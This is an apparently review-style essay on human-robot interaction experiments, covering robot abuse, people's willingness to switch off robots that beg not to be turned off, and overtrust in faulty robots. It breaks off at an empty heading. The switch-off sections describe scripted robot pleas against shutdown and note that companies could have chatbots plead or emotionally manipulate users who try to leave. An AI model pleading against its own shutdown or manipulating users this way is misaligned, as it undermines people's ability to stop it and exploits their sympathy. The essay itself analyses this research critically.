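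The interviews also show that people can be reluctant even when they respond quickly. Most people stood up without protest, yet 31 of the 65 said they felt relieved when the experimenter stopped them, and 29 described negative emotions such as guilt or anxiety. One said they had been ready to cry. Thirty-seven had not wanted to hit Pepper but went ahead because they believed it was an essential part of the experiment. One of them said she would have refused if the experimenter had asked her to hit her own robot at home.

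### Under orders

Bartneck had already tested how far such obedience goes. In the early 1960s, Milgram told people to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, the learner was out of sight, and 65% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the learner sat in the same room, 40% did.

In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck and colleagues repeated the second version with a robot as the learner. The experimenter told 20 students and employees of a Dutch university that the robot had a new learning algorithm sensitive to electricity. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, said that the shocks were hurting it and begged the participant to stop. If someone wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times. All 20 went to 450 volts. According to the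 paper, participants pitied the robot, but those who wanted to stop always gave in when the experimenter pressed them.

The researchers concluded that people have fewer qualms about abusing a robot than about abusing a person, and that the theory of computers as social actors has limits. The direction of the difference is hard to dispute, but its size is uncertain. If one person in eight would refuse, a sample of 20 would still contain no refusals about 7% of the time. The comparison group was Milgram's participants, tested four decades earlier. Participants may also not have believed the robot was in pain. *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) reports that people have questioned whether electric shocks do anything to a robot.

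People seem more likely to refuse to shock a humanlike victim, even when they know it is artificial. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) compares its result with an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues in which the learner was a virtual woman. Of the 23 people who could see her, 17 gave the highest shock and six refused. Everyone who communicated with her only by text gave the highest shock. Nobody refused in Bartneck and Hu's experiment, which used a physical robot. This fits the earlier evidence that human shape matters more than having a body, but the two experiments took place in different laboratories with different procedures.

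Because nobody had refused, Bartneck and Hu suspected that people might have gone even further if the experiment had let them. In the next experiment, reported in *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), the researchers gave 25 students a flashlight and three minutes with a small crawling robot. The robot steered towards the light for 14 of them, but for the other 11 the researchers had turned down one of its sensors, so it wandered about. A laptop then displayed the same verdict for everyone, that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed over a hammer and said the participant had to kill the robot at once, before it could pass its genes to the next generation.

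Participants hit the "smart" robot 3.36 times on average and the "stupid" one 9.64 times, a difference that is barely statistically significant. They may have spared the smart robot because they saw it as "sort of alive", as Bartneck and Hu speculate, or because they thought it cost more. But the number of hits is an even more ambiguous measure than hesitation. A participant who pitied the robot might tap it gently several times, or kill it with one hard blow to spare it suffering, and the videos show both behaviors. The number of hits also did not correlate reliably with the number of pieces, and the smart robots were about as badly damaged as the stupid ones.

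The researchers had also planned to time people's hesitation, but the camera failed to record sound in most sessions. They could not run more sessions because the participants had destroyed all the robots.

Several students said they felt bad, and one called the robot "innocent". In the few usable videos almost everyone giggled or laughed, which Bartneck and Hu compare to the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) goes beyond the data in saying that people felt guilt and shame when they destroyed the smart robot. The questionnaire covered the robot's intelligence and included a space for comments, but had no question about guilt or shame.

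Rossmy and colleagues told 20 participants that a six-legged robot was learning to walk along a path and needed punishment whenever it strayed. Participants scolded the robot in the first two trials, shone a flashlight at the place where its eyes would be in the next two, and broke off a leg in each of the last three. The robot trembled at the light and at the loss of a leg. Participants preferred the more abstract punishments and felt uncomfortable with those that resembled the punishment of a human, so they minded the kind of act they were performing as well as the damage to the machine.

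### When people can choose

In all these experiments, someone in charge wanted the participant to hurt the robot. To find out how much people care about the robot, researchers need to take away the order and offer an alternative.

*Can you feel sorry for a robot?* (Radboud University, 2024) describes a test from Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at the university, in which participants could either do a boring task or shake a robot violently. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people were happy to shake the robot when it was silent, but chose the boring task when it made pitiful sounds.

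This is better evidence of concern than a pause, because people gave up their own time. But a whimper is an unpleasant noise, and someone might do a dull task to avoid it just as they would to avoid a car alarm. A comparison with an equally unpleasant sound that does not suggest suffering would show whether people were responding to anything beyond an unpleasant noise.

Guilt helps to distinguish a reaction to a robot from a reaction to a noise, since people don't feel guilty about a car alarm. Oberlender and Erel report that Wieringa and colleagues found in 2023 that people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that did not respond. Radboud University likewise reports that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that shows distress. Neither account gives the size of the difference. People can also feel guilty without believing that the robot suffered,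 just as they can feel guilty about wasting food or breaking a promise to themselves.

Harming a robot may even add to people's belief that it can suffer. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, by Wieringa and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about a robot called George and the man in charge of him, Dr Richardson. In one version Dr Richardson regularly oiled George's circuits, and in the other he stabbed George's sensors with a scalpel. People who read about the stabbing thought George more capable of feeling pain. Psychologists call this effect the harm-made mind. They think it happens because people understand a wrong as something one party does to another, so when they see a wrongdoer they look for a victim who can feel it.

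Reading about the abuse had a mixed effect on how people saw the rest of George's mind. Those who thought him more capable of pain also attributed more of a mind to him in general. But when perceived capacity for pain was held constant, people who read about the abuse attributed less of a mind to him than people who read about the oiling. The researchers interpret this as dehumanisation. They had expected the harm to matter more if George could detect and show emotions, but found no evidence that it did.

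These experiments suggest that pressure on AI policy doesn't always begin with a robot's own cues. Sometimes people see a robot as a victim because someone has treated it cruelly. If a video of the mistreatment spread, a machine that few people had thought about could gain sympathy.

Witnesses who sympathize with an abused robot may not step in. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) staged the abuse of a robot in front of participants and varied whether it showed emotion, briefly shut down or ignored the abuse. More participants said they had intervened when the robot showed emotion than when it ignored the abuse, but more moved the robot in response to the abuse when it ignored what was happening. Participants felt the most personal distress when the robot shut down.

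One reaction from the robot upset people most, another led the most people to report intervening, and a third was the one after which the most people moved the robot. An experiment that asked only about feelings, or only about what people said they did, would have wrongly predicted which robot people were most likely to move. Witnesses may feel less need to pick up a robot that has protested for itself than one that just sits there.

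### Robots among the public

Some people hurt robots in malls and on streets without an experimenter urging them to. In 2015 Dražen Brščić and colleagues reported that children obstructed and abused a robot in a shopping mall. As Rossmy and colleagues describe it, Brščić's team responded by having the robot move closer to the parents when children approached. This relied on the parents' presence to protect the robot, rather than on persuading the children that it deserved better treatment.

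Rossmy and colleagues list group dynamics, curiosity and enjoyment among the reasons for such behaviour. Many children don't see robots as mere things. In an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, children watched experimenters put a robot into a closet. Of these children, 46% thought this was fair to the robot, while all of them thought it would be fine for a broom and 2% thought it would be fine for a person. A child may torment a robot to see whether it will get upset, because she suspects that it can.

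Adults vary as much. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a field trial in which Rehm and Krogsager left a small humanoid robot in a semi-public place. Some passers-by were rude to it, and others were polite or showed concern. A laboratory average would hide this split. The split matters for politics because a small number of people on either side can exert most of the public pressure.

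The destruction of hitchBOT drew the most attention. The robot was about three feet tall, with a bucket for a body and pool noodles for arms, and relied on strangers to carry it from place to place. In 2015 its makers sent it to cross the United States. Two weeks and 300 miles later, it lay in a Philadelphia street with its head severed and its arms torn off, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* (2024).

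According to Oberlender and Erel's summary of an analysis of Twitter responses by Fraser and colleagues, people expressed intense negative emotions and considered the destruction morally wrong, and some wrote that someone had "murdered" hitchBOT. The harm-made mind may have contributed to this reaction, and so may hitchBOT's name, personality and long story of travel and kindness. Darling and colleagues gave Frank the same kinds of detail in a single paragraph. The tweets don't measure how widespread these feelings were, because people who didn't care about hitchBOT had little reason to write about it.

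People have treated other machines on the streets worse and shown them much less sympathy. Popular Science reports that people slashed the tyres of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, burned a Waymo car in 2024 and kicked over delivery robots. San Francisco residents reportedly knocked over a patrol robot and smeared it with faeces after an animal shelter used it to monitor homeless people. In June 2025, people protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles set fire to several more Waymo cars.

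These machines give few of the cues that hold people back in the laboratory. They don't whimper, and most have no face. The attackers also often had a grievance that went beyond the machine itself. The patrol robot was used by people who wanted the homeless gone, and a driverless car can remind people of the jobs that automation may take. The neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska suggests that people ostracise robots as they ostracise human outsiders. That could explain gratuitous kicking, but the people who attacked the patrol robot had a grievance against those who used it.

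### Protection for the robot, the owner or the public

hitchBOT came closest to producing a demand on the robot's own behalf. People who write that someone "murdered" a robot are treating it as a victim. Yet Oberlender and Erel's account describes grief and blame, with no campaign for a change in the law. The mourners had no obvious target for one, since the culprits were unknown and no company or legislature had decided hitchBOT's fate. In this respect the case differs from one in which a company harms a machine that its customers love.

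Attacks on cars and patrol robots raise questions of property and public safety, and existing law already covers much of this. For example, a company whose car is burned can report arson. The political grievance in the patrol robot's case was against the robot, and its attackers presumably thought the people it was watching needed protection.

People's condemnation of those who abuse robots could also lead to laws against it, whether or not robots have interests. Participants in the experiments about George judged Dr Richardson to be less kind and helpful towards others when he stabbed the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people sixteen clips of violence and found no significant difference in how immoral they thought it was to abuse a robot or a human. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that cruelty to robots reveals vice, but kindness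 to them doesn't reveal a corresponding virtue. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested whether ordinary people's judgments follow this pattern, and the results did not confirm that they do.

If people see cruelty to robots as a sign of bad character, some may support laws against it to protect humans and animals. Kate Darling, who led the mallet experiment, has proposed legal protection for social robots. But people can judge Dr Richardson harshly without wanting him prosecuted, and these experiments did not measure whether participants wanted that.

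Wieringa uses her results to argue for government rules on when robots and chatbots may express emotions, to protect the people who pity them. She worries that companies will charge for relief from guilt, for instance with a virtual pet that the owner must pay to feed. She opposes a complete ban on emotional expression because emotional robots might help in therapy. Most of her participants also thought that a robot should react realistically to mistreatment, to signal that violence is not acceptable.

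## Whether people will switch a robot off

People rarely have a reason to hit a robot, but every owner switches one off, and a company does something similar when it withdraws an AI system. Switching a robot off also does no visible damage, so someone who holds back is less likely to be worried about the machine's price. In most of the experiments, the robot objects with a scripted plea or protest when the participant is about to switch it off.

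### Erasing a robot that begs

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) was the earliest of these experiments and used the highest stakes. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes in partnership with iCat, a cat-like robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. Software made the robot's suggestions either good or poor. The robot either asked politely whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

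The instructions said that participants would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg. To switch it off, participants turned a dial, which gradually slowed the robot's speech. Turning the dial back sped the speech up again.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The researchers had tested 49 but excluded seven because of a fault in the game and four because of other irregularities. With only 38 people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 9%.

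Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* wrongly reported that an observing scientist forced every participant to switch the robot off. The experimenter had left the room, and Bartneck and colleagues write that they did not force participants or encourage them any further, and that participants could have left the robot on. IEEE Spectrum reported this correctly. However, the researchers don't mention telling participants they had this choice, and the instructions implied that they didn't.

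The robot's behaviour affected how long people took to switch it off. Those who had played with the smart, agreeable robot took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 17.7 for the agreeable but stupid one, 15.3 for the smart but disagreeable one, and 11.8 for the stupid, disagreeable one.

The threefold difference between the extremes is very uncertain. Only eight people played with the smart, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. Across all four groups, the effect of intelligence was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the effect of agreeableness was somewhat clearer (p = 0.015). Bartneck and colleagues urge great care because the groups were so small.

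They interpret the delay as a sign that the robot seemed alive, since switching it off could only be bad for it if it was alive to some degree. People apparently enjoyed playing with the smart robot less than with the stupid one, so being sorry to end an enjoyable game doesn't explain the delay with the smart robot. But the measured delay ran from the order to switch off until the dial reached "off", so it included any time people spent listening to the robot beg. People may listen longer to a partner that has been polite and useful, whether or not they think it is alive.

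### An objection when switching off is optional

Every robot in Bartneck's experiment begged, so the results can't show whether begging made any difference. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this with 85 people, nearly all of them students, at a German university. Each spent about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot NAO, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator controlled the robot.

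With some participants the robot was friendly. It joked, talked about its birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With others it was businesslike and only recorded their answers. At the end, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot then cried out to about half the participants not to switch it off, because it was scared that it would not "brighten up again", and stayed silent with the rest.

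Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on. Of the 42 who did not hear it, one did. The proportions are 30.2% and 2.4%, a difference of about 28 percentage points. To see how much chance could have moved that figure, we can calculate its standard error from the two proportions and the group sizes:

√(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.074

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14.5 percentage points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 13 to 42 points. This formula can be unreliable when a count is as low as one, but Newcombe's method, which is more accurate with small counts, gives almost the same range, from 13 to 43.

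The objection almost certainly changed what some people did. At the low end of the interval, it would persuade about one person in eight to leave the robot on, and at the high end about two in five. Most people would still switch the robot off, as 30 of the 43 did here. The interval covers only the uncertainty from testing 85 people, not how the result might change with older people, a robot they had owned for years or a direct order.

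The experimenter only offered people the option of switching the robot off, although Popular Science wrote that 13 of them "refused to comply". When the researchers asked whether the experimenter's wording had sounded like a request or a free choice, the answers varied widely and averaged 2.92 on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Some people probably heard a polite instruction, and others an offer they could ignore. They also lost nothing by leaving the robot on.

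The 14 people who left it on, including the one whose robot had stayed silent, explained why in writing, and some gave more than one reason:

| Reason for leaving the robot on | Number (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for it | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Feared doing something wrong | 2 |
| Was surprised by the objection | 1 |

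Compassion and respect for the robot's wishes were the most common reasons. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good human would not want to put anyone or anything in a position to experience fear. These explanations are better evidence of concern for the robot than a delay in switching it off, although people wrote them afterwards and may have looked for a respectable reason. The three who mentioned free choice might well have switched the robot off if the experimenter had told them to, so the experimenter's wording could have changed the result.

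### Why friendliness did not help the robot

Horstmann and colleagues expected people to spare the friendly robot more often, but the style of conversation had no significant effect. Electronics360 reports that of the 13 people who left the robot on after it objected, eight had talked with the businesslike robot and five with the friendly one. That gap is far too small to show that a businesslike manner helps a robot stay on, as the headline of The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) could suggest. It also doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

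People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked the robot more reported more stress after deciding whether to switch it off. This indirect effect of friendliness on stress was small. If it is real, a friendly manner can make switching a robot off more unpleasant without making people less likely to do it.

Surprisingly, among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had talked with the businesslike one hesitated longer. They waited an average of 14.4 seconds after it finished objecting, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had talked with the friendly one. When the robot didn't object, people waited about four or five seconds, whether it had been businesslike or friendly.

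The researchers explain this as surprise. A robot that has talked about its birthday might plausibly complain about the dark, but people need longer to make sense of a cry of fear from one that has only been recording answers. The effect was strongest among technology enthusiasts, and the researchers suggest that they were waiting to see what the robot would do next. The size of the effect is uncertain, because only 30 people switched off an objecting robot, split between the two kinds of conversation. Switch-off times after the businesslike conversation also varied so much that a few very slow people may account for much of the average.

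This undermines the idea that people hesitate longer because they care more. In Bartneck's experiment, people hesitated longer with the more agreeable robot, whereas here they hesitated less with the friendlier one. The two experiments used different robots and timed different periods, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Surprise also slowed people down when Riddoch and Cross asked them to hit Pepper. None of the papers on switching robots off reports measuring empathic concern, which helped Darling and colleagues separate pity from other reasons for waiting.

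### An objection against an instruction

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, came closer to a real conflict between a robot and a person in charge. Before the task began, they told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a NAO robot when the task ended. Each student guided the robot across a board, took turns with it at guiding each other, or only described a route to the robot. When the student went to switch it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

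The researchers counted 35 people, or 33%, as not switching it off. The rate was similar whether the student had been the robot's supervisor (29%), its equal (34%) or just a conversation partner (36%). The overall figure looks very close to the 30% in the German experiment. In *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Őrsi (2024) concludes that about a third of people will obey such a request regardless of context.

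The two figures measure different things, however. Őrsi and colleagues included in their figure people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter, who was in the room behind a partition, then assured them that they could safely switch the robot off and that it would not be harmed. In the end, everybody switched it off. Some of the 35 may have been determined to spare the robot, but others were asking for guidance after something unexpected happened.

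In both the Hungarian experiment and Bartneck's, the experimenter had told people to switch the robot off, and it ended up off every time. Bartneck's participants were alone and had no one to ask, so someone who was unsure would only have had a longer hesitation time. In Hungary, an equally unsure person who stopped to check with the experimenter would have counted as complying with the robot. The German participants had only been offered the chance to switch the robot off, and 13 of them left it on after it objected.

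The Hungarian experiment also had no group with a silent robot. Given the German result, the objection probably caused most of the hesitation, but some students may have checked with the experimenter anyway because they were afraid of breaking an expensive machine. None of the students had dealt with a humanoid robot before.

### Attitudes towards robots

There is only weak evidence that people's attitudes toward robots affect whether they switch off one that objects. Őrsi and colleagues report that positive attitudes made students more likely to leave NAO on, and Oberlender and Erel repeat this finding. But in a direct comparison, students who switched the robot off did not differ significantly in their negative attitudes from those who left it on (p = 0.388).

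Negative attitudes were related to switching the robot off only in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors at once. The researchers' first model did not fit the data significantly, so they tried variations and chose the best. In the chosen model, each additional point on the scale of negative attitudes multiplied the odds of switching the robot off by 1.67. Searching through models this way makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are.

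The same model linked tension to leaving the robot on. But the students answered the questions about tension afterwards. These included how unsure they had been about turning NAO off and how hard it had been to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Someone who had stopped to ask for help would naturally report both, so the tension score partly measures the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

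Őrsi and colleagues also cite the German experiment as confirming that negative attitudes reduce compliance. Horstmann and colleagues actually found that attitudes were linked to how long people hesitated before switching the robot off. People with strongly negative attitudes took about as long whether or not the robot objected, while those with less negative attitudes took longer when it did.

People's beliefs about the mind may also affect whether they switch a robot off. Őrsi and colleagues summarise a 2019 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people who thought of mind and body as separate had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more likely to switch one off while it protested. Őrsi and colleagues add that Spatola did not publish how many people switched the robot off, so his results can't show how common it was to give in to its protests.

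### How well the findings have held up

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of these experiments, which would repeat the original procedure with new people. The Hungarian experiment comes closest to replicating the German one, but it changed the instruction, the task and the definition of leaving the robot on. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, warn that research on people and robots often uses small samples, which have caused problems in psychology. A statistically significant result from a small experiment tends to exaggerate the effect, because a more modest result would not have been significant. This is a particular concern for the 34.5 seconds in Bartneck's experiment.

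An experiment in which a robot protested against a different command offers some indirect support. Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, had students order NAO to knock down towers of cans. NAO had just finished building the red one and had told them it took a long time and that it was very proud of it. All ten students had the robot knock the red tower down when it obeyed without complaint, compared with six out of ten when it protested and showed distress.

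With groups of ten, that difference is significant only in a one-tailed test. The students could also finish the task by knocking down a different tower, although their instructions said that the more cans fell, the better. Similarly, people in the German experiment could go along with the robot without losing anything. Both results suggest that people will often respect a robot's stated wishes when they have little to lose. Those wishes don't have to concern the robot's own survival, since NAO was protecting a pile of cans.

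### When the stop itself looks like a death

A robot can upset people as it shuts down even if it says nothing. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm appeared to follow their work with interest. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, it slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

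Asked to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 people who saw the abrupt stop used negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". After the gradual stop, 17 of 20 used neutral terms, often saying that the arm had gone to sleep. This difference of 70 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small. Eighteen of the 20 who saw the arm collapse wanted the movement redesigned, and some suggested that it fold up slowly, which they had not seen it do.

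The words alone don't show that the students thought something had died. People say that a phone or a car battery has died without mourning it. Some students went further and called the collapse tragic or sad. But the arm had greeted them with a nod and leaned towards the screws as they worked, so it had behaved much more socially than most factory equipment.

Students who saw the arm fold up gently rated it as more alive and more intelligent than the other students did (d of about 0.8 for both). A designer who uses a gentle ending to make people comfortable switching a machine off could therefore also make it seem more alive. The experiment measured reactions to switching the arm off, but it did not test whether seeing the gentle ending would make people less willing to do it again, because each student switched the arm off only once, before seeing how it would stop.

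### Pausing, deleting and altering

Switching a machine off can affect it in very different ways. *Pausing* stops the machine but keeps its memory and settings, so it can resume as before. *Deleting* permanently removes its memory or whatever makes it behave as it does. *Altering* keeps the machine running but changes its memory, personality or abilities. If people object to harming the machine, they should mind deletion much more than a pause. Whether alteration is a harm may depend on what changed and what they valued in the old version.

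| Experiment | What switching off meant | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| iCat, 2007 | Permanent deletion | The robot's intelligence and manner |
| NAO in Germany, 2018 | A pause, though the robot feared it would not wake | The objection and the style of conversation |
| NAO in Hungary, 2024 | A pause | The participant's role in the task |
| Robotic arm, 2025 | A pause to prevent overheating | How the arm stopped moving |

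None of these experiments compared a pause with a deletion, and none tested whether people would agree to alter a robot. Seo's experiment, in which NAO lost its memory and came back with a new voice, comes closest to alteration. But participants had no say in what happened, and the procedure combined deletion with alteration, so they could have pitied the robot for either.

Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate especially when a robot would lose its memory or personality. That is plausible, but his experiment could not test it because every participant dealt with a robot facing the same permanent loss. The results across the experiments even show the opposite pattern, since no one spared the robot that faced deletion and 13 people spared one that faced only a pause. The most likely reason is that the experimenter in the first case ordered people to switch the robot off, while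 the one in the second only offered them the option. The German participants may also have believed that the robot was afraid. One of them felt sorry for NAO because it had said it was scared of not waking up again.

To find out how much permanence matters, researchers would have to give everyone the same robot, objection and instruction, and vary only whether they say the shutdown is permanent. Without such an experiment, the 28-point effect of an objection to a pause is a poor guide to how people will react when a company permanently withdraws a model or changes its personality. The effect could be larger because more is at stake, or smaller if the system never pleads.

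### Stopping a machine in a hurry

Unlike these participants, an operator who has to stop a dangerous machine knows why it must stop, has probably stopped it before and may have to answer for any delay. The experiments give little reason to expect her to refuse, since people who were clearly told to switch the robot off always did so eventually. But they suggest that an unexpected plea could slow her down.

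In Germany, people took an average of 10 seconds to switch off a robot that objected, compared with 4.7 seconds for a silent one. In Hungary, students took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide, with averages from about 9 to 45 seconds across groups divided by role and decision. Delays this long give an industrial robot enough time to injure someone. Őrsi therefore argues that robots in dangerous settings should do as little as possible that doesn't fit the task. If surprise causes much of the delay, training and repetition should shorten it, but nobody has tested people who have heard the same plea many times.

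The design of the off switch also caused delays. Of the 71 people who tried to switch NAO off in Germany, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 participants needed help from the experimenter. A short press of the button produced a status report, and people had to hold the button down to switch the robot off. An emergency stop that works at the first touch would probably save more time than any attempt to address the operator's feelings.

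The simplest way to reduce people's reluctance to switch a robot off is to build robots that don't object. When the robot didn't object, only one of 42 people left it on. Reassurance may also help. In Hungary, everyone who hesitated switched the NAO robot off after the experimenter told them it would come to no harm, though they may have been responding to his authority as much as to the reassurance. Stopping a robot gradually seems to make switching it off less upsetting, but the robotic arm's motors kept running until it had folded up. A machine that can hurt people would still need a separate control that cuts the power at once.

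The person who shuts down a large AI system may never hear it plead, because an engineer can shut down a server without talking to the chatbot that runs on it. Users hear what the chatbot says but can't shut down the whole system. If its objections have any effect, it will probably be through users who complain to the company, as some have done when companies retired models.

A company could also exploit people's reluctance. In the German experiment, a short plea changed what some people did after ten minutes with a robot, even when the robot had been businesslike throughout. A subscription service could have its chatbot plead when a customer tries to cancel. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines a milder version, in which a companion chatbot replies to a user who is about to leave. Participants chatted with one for 15 minutes, sent it a farewell, and then reported how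 its reply had made them feel. Leaving a chat is much less final than shutting a system down, but it happens far more often, which gives companies many more chances to profit.

A ban on all objections by robots would also block useful ones. Briggs and Scheutz studied protest because they wanted robots to be able to talk people out of unethical commands. A robot that warns its operator that someone is standing in the way is objecting to an order, and the operator ought to hesitate. Rules on what machines may say would have to distinguish warnings about danger to people from pleas on the machine's own behalf.

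## How humanlike design changes trust in a machine

A robot's warnings are useful only if its operator believes them, but believing a faulty robot can be dangerous. Designers give machines names, voices and faces partly to put people at ease. If people then rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, this could cause accidents, which bring calls for regulation.

"Trust" can mean several things here. *Reported trust* is what people say on a questionnaire. *Reliance* is what they do, such as following a robot down a corridor or changing an answer on its advice. *Justified trust* is trust that matches how well the machine works. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* calls this calibrated trust and argues that designers should aim for it rather than for robots that people follow blindly. Judging whether trust is justified requires studying the machine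 as well as the person.

People can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Three remotely operated combat robots went to Iraq in 2007 after a history of moving unexpectedly, which testers had traced to faults such as a loose wire. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers had strengthened the design by then, but soldiers still refused to take the robots on patrol. Another military unit named its bomb-disposal robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*). The unit gave these honours for good work, so in this case the robot's competence seems to have come before the humanlike treatment.

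### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether humanlike features increase trust. They randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. Some people drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The rest had a car with the same abilities that the researchers named Iris, referred to as female and gave a recorded human voice. The voice used much the same script that an experimenter read to people in the unnamed self-driving car.

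People rated the car after driving it for about six minutes. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they measured the change in each person's heart rate and had 42 students rate from video how startled each person looked.

People in Iris stayed calmer than people in the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.68), but the two groups' stated trust in the car did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). The name and voice raised trust only as measured by physical reactions and by an overall score that includes them, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that trust rose on every kind of measure as the car became more humanlike.

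Staying calm in a crash is also a questionable measure of reliance, because a pleasant voice might soothe someone who would still grab the wheel. The share of time people spent looking away from the road is closer to what safety regulators worry about. It was below 3% in both self-driving cars, with no sign that Iris made people less attentive.

The researchers describe Iris as seeming to have a more humanlike mind, but their four questions were about how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These mostly concern agency, and none is about emotion. The experiment therefore suggests that a name and a voice can make a machine seem more capable, but it gives little evidence on whether people trust a machine more when they think it has feelings.

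### Following a robot that has just failed

The people in Iris had no particular reason to doubt the car. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues gave some participants a reason to doubt a robot, then staged a fire. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", led each participant to a conference room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and circled there. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red, was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

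In the main experiment of Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), all 26 people followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. With only 13 people in that half, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 25%. The paper's total of 42 volunteers includes smaller follow-up tests. In some of these, an experimenter said that the robot had broken down, and people still followed it. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Only some people obeyed it, but most did not leave the way they had come in, so others presumably hesitated or waited.

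This is strong evidence that participants relied on the robot, but it is less clear that they were foolish to do so. Someone who sees smoke in the corridor she came in by has some reason to try another way out. Washburn and colleagues report that only about a third of the participants had noticed the other doorway. If so, many were not choosing between the robot and an exit they knew. The experiment also did not vary how humanlike the robot was. The robot's label and apparent official role may have mattered more than its white "arms".

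The sense of emergency seems to matter. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. Robinette's team suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In a simulation described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), however, a robot directed people one way while an animated crowd went another, and people were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one.

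People also go along with faulty robots when there is no emergency. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to a house near their university, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot greeted them. The robot worked properly for some people, but for others it did something other than what they had selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then asked every participant to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it supplied.

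People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but followed its requests about as often. Altogether, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that comparison is about plus or minus 29 percentage points, so the faults could have reduced compliance considerably without the experiment detecting it. Compliance did differ significantly between requests whose effects could be undone and those whose effects could not.

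In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues analysed how the participants explained their behaviour. Twenty-six of the 40 described being on something like autopilot, following instructions without questioning them. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence that they trusted the robot, since they may have trusted the university not to let anything bad happen. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which people hit robots on request.

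A robot's social behaviour may affect people's trust more than its accuracy does, at least when they can't check its answers. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people searched for clues with a robot and then took a reasoning test in which it recommended an answer to each question. The researcher had warned them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. The paper concludes that people trust an attentive robot even when it is wrong. But nobody told the participants which answers were right, so they had little chance to adjust their trust to the robot's performance.

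### When people don't comply

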